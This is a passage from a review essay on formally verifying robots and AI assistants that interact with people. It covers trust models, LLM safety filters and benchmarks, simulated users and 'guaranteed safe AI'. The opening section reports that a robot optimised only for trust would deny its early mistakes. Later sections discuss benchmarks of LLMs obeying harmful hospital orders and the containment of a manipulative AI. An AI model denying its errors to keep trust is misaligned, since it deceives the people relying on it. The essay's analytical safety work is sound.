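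Denying a mistake can also help a robot keep a person's trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how trust shifts between two levels, high and low, when a robot delivers medicine. After a failure, high trust stays high with probability 0.88 if the robot denies its mistake and 0.83 if it gives a detailed explanation. Low trust recovers with probability 0.1 after an explanation and never after a denial. For someone who starts with high trust and sees only failures, denial gives the higher chance of high trust up to the fifth failure, and explanation does from the sixth. A robot designed only to keep trust high would therefore deny its early mistakes. The calculation assumes that a fifth denial is as believable as the first, which seems unlikely.

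Other models show the same general pattern. In the model that *When To Seek Help* (2024) fits to experimental data, trust rises with success and falls with failure. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) also makes trust depend on the person's own performance.

Yu and colleagues made trust part of the requirement. Their self-driving car has to visit three junctions in order. The driver's trust must never fall below 2 out of 7, and on arrival the probability that it is 6 or 7 must be at least one half. The calculation is approximate, but its upper and lower bounds differ by at most 0.01. For two sets of junctions, the best plans had predicted success probabilities of 0.84 and 0.73. In the driving simulator, 18 of the 21 drivers met the requirements for the first set and 17 for the second. These results are consistent with the predictions, but 18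 out of 21 is also consistent with any true rate from 64% to 97%.

The printed formula is weaker than the requirement. In simplified form, it is

(trust not low) U (F (junctions visited and trust high))

"Until" requires the driver's trust to hold only until the right-hand side becomes true. Because the right-hand side begins with "eventually", it is already true at the start of every trip that ends well. A trip on which the driver's trust collapses and then recovers would therefore satisfy the formula.

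Planning is difficult when the robot cannot observe a person's trust in it, but checking a finished program is easier because the model checker has access to the whole state and can treat trust as an ordinary variable. Seven trust levels make the model at most seven times larger. Measuring how trust changes is harder than handling the larger model.

### A logic for trust

A single score cannot distinguish trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intentions. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a temporal logic with a separate operator for each. The logic can express, for example, that one agent will eventually trust another, with at least a given probability, to complete a task.

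Their main example is an investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, then either shares the money equally or keeps it all. Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to be an investor, who in this case will share, or an opportunist, who won't. After she has invested, the logic gives three values for "Bob shares next":

- Competence trust is 1, because Bob is able to share whichever type he is.
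- Disposition trust is 1/2, because only an investor is willing to share.
- Belief is 3/8, because Alice expects even an investor to share only three times in four, and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

Disposition trust depends on what each type of Bob would actually do, which Alice cannot observe. Huang and colleagues accept that it might be more natural to base it on her own expectations.

The logic is expressive but costly. Trust can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the general checking problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every such question. Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions that a program can solve:

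- If the formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
- If it concerns one agent's trust over the long run, and the model meets several further conditions, the memory needed grows only polynomially, but the time may still be exponential.
- If it asks only whether trust eventually becomes complete, in a narrow class of formulas, the time grows polynomially.

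They considered the fixed-horizon version the most practical to implement, but it excludes properties such as "the resident always trusts the robot". They had not yet built a tool in 2019. Kwiatkowska's later work with Yu uses a single trust score.

### Who is missing from the models?

The dormitory results suggest that being with others makes people more willing to help a robot. The hospital missions include up to four people, but each person is equally likely to obey whether alone or with others. SAFER-HRC's search covers combinations of two workers' errors, whatever their cause. Askarpour also lists models of miscommunication between several operators of critical systems. Bystanders are central to the strawberry study, but the resident in the Care-O-bot model never has visitors.

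None of the main case studies includes a child. Wagner notes that an evacuation robot may have to communicate differently with children, and that poor health can make it harder for a person to leave or understand directions. Evacuees may also wait for the robot, block its way or crowd around it.

Stocker's home-care example includes a person with dementia but treats them as rational. Salem and colleagues warn that a person with dementia could take an overdose if a faulty robot repeated a medication reminder. A simple model could store whether the resident has taken a tablet separately from whether they remember taking it, and let the memory fail at any time. A model checker could then search for runs that end in an overdose.

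Askarpour writes that a human model should cover malicious use, but the review's comparison table has no column for it, and the welding-cell study excludes it. Games can include deliberate misuse. In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work treated people either as opponents or as random. Their games combine strategic choices with random events, and a new way of constructing the models improved scalability about a hundredfold. But a game covers only the misuse that its listed moves allow. The dormitory study suggests one kind that a designer could easily overlook, using a robot to get past a locked door.

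The table compares what the main case studies assumed about people.

| Case study | People | Assumed behaviour | Does the robot's record change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-O-bot, 2014–2016 | One resident | Chooses freely among 6 to 133 options | No, but the options can come in any order |
| BERT 2 handover, 2016 | One trained person | Always cooperates | No |
| SAFER-HRC, 2016–2020 | One or two workers | Do the task with a limited number of errors | No, but errors can come at any point |
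| Welding cell, 2020–2022 | One trained worker | Makes honest errors at guessed rates | No |
| Hospital robot, 2020–2023 | Patients and doctors | Tire, and disobey at chosen rates | No |
| Reachable sets, 2022–2026 | Anyone the sensors detect | Move in any way within speed limits | Irrelevant within those limits |
| Self-driving car, 2023 | One driver | Takes over more often when trust is low | Yes |
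| Strawberry robot, 2025 | Passers-by | Approach at rates that depend on awareness | No |

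## What follows for checking AI systems that deal with people?

Most of the robots in these studies ran programs that people could read. The Liverpool group translated Care-O-bot's 31 rules one by one, but a robot run by a large language model has no such rules to translate. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and it may respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing.

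Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, described the difficulty before language models were directing robots. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as

E, M ⊨ P

meaning that in environment E, system M satisfies property P. For a device driver, the boundary between M and E is clear, so engineers can let the environment do anything that the boundary permits. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that E should contain. If the engineers respond by allowing almost anything, the tool reports so many unrealistic failures that its results are useless. Seshia and colleagues call this the environment-modelling problem, and they count people as part of the environment.

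They suggest reducing it by gathering data to improve the environment model and by having the running system check whether the assumptions behind its proof still hold.

It is also hard to write a formal specification for a neural network. One recommendation is to instead specify what the whole system must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object.

### A checked layer around an unchecked model

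Engineers can enforce a requirement on the whole system by leaving the language model unverified and using a filter to check each action it proposes, as the Munich shield does for other neural networks. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes two filters for language models. One, by Hafez and others, constrains the robot's behaviour whatever the model outputs. The other, RoboGuard, turns general safety goals into rules for the current situation and changes plans that break those rules.

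A system called SELP intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing its plan. It translates safety constraints into temporal logic and blocks any continuation that would violate them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports that SELP was safe 95.2% of the time in a drone navigation test, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 without constraints. A perfect filter with the right formula would reach 100%, so some of the remaining failures may come from the translation into logic. Tumova and colleagues note that such translation has become a popular use of language models, and that some researchers are trying to guarantee that it is correct.

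A filter can enforce only what it can measure. It can stop a robot when someone is within half a metre, but no simple measurement covers "do not hand over the tool blade-first" or "pause if the operator seems distracted". Bajrami and colleagues regard rules like these last two as the real reason to involve a language model in safety decisions.

### Language models in charge of robots

Their benchmark begins with rules that an ordinary program could enforce, on the reasoning that a model which ignores a numerical limit can't be trusted with a vague one. The models direct a humanoid robot under five rules based on the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2:

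- Stop if the camera disconnects.
- Move at no more than 30% of full speed if a person is within one metre.
- Do not move at all if a person is within half a metre.
- Sit down if the battery falls below 15%.
- Stay inside the workspace.

In the main results, the robot and the operator exist only as text. Each of four models received scripted commands and made-up sensor readings in ten sessions of 100 commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few or no violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. When a command was too fast, only Gemini consistently slowed down to the permitted speed instead of refusing to move.

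The researchers also tried replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. This reduced other behavioural problems by 42% to 57% in the three commercial models, but GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, even though its instructions still included the safety rules. A change that seems to affect only cost can therefore affect safety too.

All four are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The bigger limitation is that every session used the same commands and operator movements. Ten sessions without a violation would show that a model handles one script reliably, but not how it handles different people.

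The rules may also conflict. The half-metre rule takes priority over the battery rule, and it is unclear from the text whether sitting down counts as moving. If it does, a humanoid with a failing battery must stay standing next to a person until the person leaves or the robot loses power, at which point it might fall on them. The tools that check SLEEC rules for conflicts could check for problems like this without analysing the language model.

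In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested whether 72 models would refuse 270 harmful orders for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving patient A the medicine labelled for patient B. On average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics, as judged by another language model. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models. Further training on medical material made no significant difference overall. Nakao and Takemoto switched off extended reasoning in almost all the models, which may have made some of them perform worse than they would in use.

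A filter that compares the name on the label with the patient's name would block the medicine order every time. A filter for orders to change a life-support machine's settings would be much harder to write, because the same order can be right or wrong depending on the patient's condition. The models were also worse at refusing plausible orders like this than openly destructive ones.

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, are not yet a good substitute for geometric collision checks. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested three of them on 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person shared a room. The models had to judge whether the situation was safe and to warn of an imminent collision. The best score on either task was 56%, using a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false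 alarms.

Care robots that already use foundation models mostly have weaker protection than a filter. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review, finds that a common safeguard is to instruct the model on what it may recommend. Few of the studies it covers report systematically how their robots fail or how a carer should step in when the system is uncertain.

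### When the system only talks

Safety standards assume a maximum speed for a worker's hand, so a tool can calculate every position the hand could reach in the next half second. There is no comparable limit on what a person may type to an AI assistant, or on what they may do after reading the answer. The most detailed Care-O-bot model gave the resident 133 options, but nobody could list every sentence a person might type.

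The modeller can sometimes group sentences by their effects instead of listing them all. Suppose an assistant controls a locked pill dispenser. Whatever the person says, the assistant either requests a tablet from the dispenser or does not. A model checker can treat this as a nondeterministic choice and prove that the dispenser never releases more than one tablet an evening. The proof holds for every possible conversation because the tablet has to pass through a machine that the designer controls.

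An assistant can cause harm by giving a person a false belief, which the person can then act on without the assistant's further involvement. If it says that a missed dose means taking two the next day, the person can get the second tablet from an old box in a drawer. The Munich shield always has a verified stop available, but stopping an assistant does not undo what it has already said. Designers also cannot count on people to reject bad instructions, since most visitors to the Robot House poured orange juice into a plant when the robot asked them to.

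The requirement is also hard to write down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and the model of the world would need to include them all. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

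### How realistic are simulated users?

Developers who can't list what people will say can still test an assistant on a sample of conversations. To save time and money, they often have a second language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies had directly compared these simulated users with real ones. Two studies from 2026 do so on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant changes orders or flight bookings and a program checks the result.

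Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Simulated users tend to stay polite, seldom complain and give all the relevant details at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from users simulated by GPT-4o. Simulated users resemble the modelled person in the handover study, who always cooperates.

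Making simulated users more lifelike is not straightforward. Four models trained specifically for role-play or for imitating users produced lower success rates than real people did, probably because they followed the task poorly. In a small trial, the researchers told another model how people differ from simulations. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

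The automatic check of success is also questionable. Users judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some users may have been mistaken about what the assistant had done. For an assistant that gives health advice, such a mistake could itself be a hazard, so a test should record both what happened and what the user thinks happened.

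In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that replacing only the model that played the user could raise an assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but there were larger errors in both directions within the set of tasks. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

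The first of these errors is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers appear to have used the same five simulated runs both to sort the tasks and to make the comparison with people. If the true success rate on a task is 20%, all five runs fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so even the same simulator would have succeeded on some of these tasks in a second round. This does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although that drop is based on only three tasks.

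In the study, simulated users also matched some groups of real users less closely than others. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated users would therefore have had the least accurate results for the people the assistant served worst.

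Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking the conclusions by having people do a smaller set of tasks. Their participants were paid to play customers, so a person with a real problem and less patience might differ even more from the simulated users.

### A world model with people in it

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that no amount of testing is enough for the most powerful AI systems. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods with three parts:

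- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

These parts correspond to the inputs and the tool in Seshia and colleagues' account, but the environment now has to include every future effect that matters for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the environment will often include people, and doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose modelling people nondeterministically, as the Liverpool group did with its resident.

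The proof should also allow for errors in the world model. In a simple example from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model of a resident is wrong on at most one day in a thousand (an invented figure), a guarantee proved for a week holds with a probability of at least 99.3%, but for a year that lower bound falls to 69%. This is a reason to prefer short guarantees and to renew them often. The calculation still depends on the daily error rate, ε, which is hard to estimate for behaviour that nobody has observed.

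Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain bugs, not that the landing would succeed. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, Dickson argues, the modeller would not know whose mind to include, because the user could post the answer online or email it to anyone. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal does not promise a failure rate of zero, since the specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm. This reply addresses the charge of overconfidence but not the problem of deciding whose mind to model.

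Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. One commenter asks how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. Robotics suggests that a sound model is easy to write but hard to make useful. A model in which people may do anything is sound, but it left the tray robot with no winning strategy. The collision proofs succeed because they assume a limit on how fast a person's body can move, and none of these proposals offers a similar limit on what people can come to believe.

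Ammann concedes much of this. She considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, less suitable where the result depends on what individuals do, and not promising for chatbots. For an AI that could manipulate people, the plan is to contain it so that it returns only solutions with a proof. Ideally, the proof would also show that no other solution is correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. A medication assistant can't work this way, because it can phrase the same correct advice in many ways, some of which may frighten a person out of taking a tablet.

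Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, approves of monitoring AI systems while they run, but says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This goes too far, because a monitor can check the assumptions the guarantee depends on. His complaint that supporters of formal verification have no demonstration to show is harder to answer.

The main attempt to provide one is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme stopped funding a specialised AI to do the modelling and proving because general models were acquiring these abilities anyway. It funded software tools for writing and checking proofs instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned call for applications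 to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The thesis mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a list of possible applications. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, which makes sense because a proof about a firewall needs few assumptions about people, but this means it is not yet testing the hardest part of the world model.

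### The handover method applied to a medication assistant

Suppose a care service wants a language model to answer residents' questions about their medicines and to operate the locked dispenser. The table shows how far the steps of the handover study would apply here.

| Step in the handover study | For the medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Set a target for success | Applies, with separate limits for missed and wrong doses |
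| Model the robot's program | Applies to the dispenser but not to the language model |
| Model what the person does | Applies to actions such as opening a drawer, but not to sentences |
| Run simulations | Applies if real users confirm the main results |
| Count failures by cause in trials | Applies to one version of the assistant |
| Put the measured rates into the model | Applies if the analyst knows how the failures depend on one another |

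Failure rates go out of date faster than they did for BERT 2. The supplier may update the language model, and the summarised conversations in Bajrami and colleagues' test show that even a change of settings can matter. The care service should therefore repeat the trials after every change. Users also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would undermine an earlier safety record.

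The handover study had no trials with an unready person, and those are the trials that matter most for the medication assistant. Researchers could run them safely with dummy tablets. Some participants would already have taken the evening tablet and would say that they had not. Others would give the wrong name for a medicine, or press the assistant for a second dose to help them sleep. In Bristol, an observer could see whether the volunteer's hand was on the table leg, but here the researchers would have to know the true situation in advance, for example by counting the tablets. They should also record what each participant does next, because even a correct answer can be misunderstood. If 299 different people took part and none took a wrong dose, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% for similar people in similar situations.

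Dependence between failures is easy to overlook when one model checks another. Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice in 2% of conversations, and a second model reviews every answer and misses 5% of the errors (both figures invented). If the failures are independent, wrong advice reaches the resident in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of conversations. Now suppose that a fifth of the errors come from an out-of-date prescription list that both models rely on. The second model misses all of these, and the rate becomes

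0.02 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.48%

which is almost five times as high. The first PRISM model of the handover made the same kind of mistake when it treated repeated sensor readings as independent.

The care service can test for this by giving the second model the assistant's recorded errors and counting how many it misses. If 2% of conversations contain an error, a thousand conversations yield only about 20. Even if the second model caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

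A nurse could review the answers instead, but the same prescription list would mislead them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in tasks that involved making decisions. A fluent wrong answer may persuade the nurse too, so the care service should measure how many errors nurses miss when they can see the assistant's answer.
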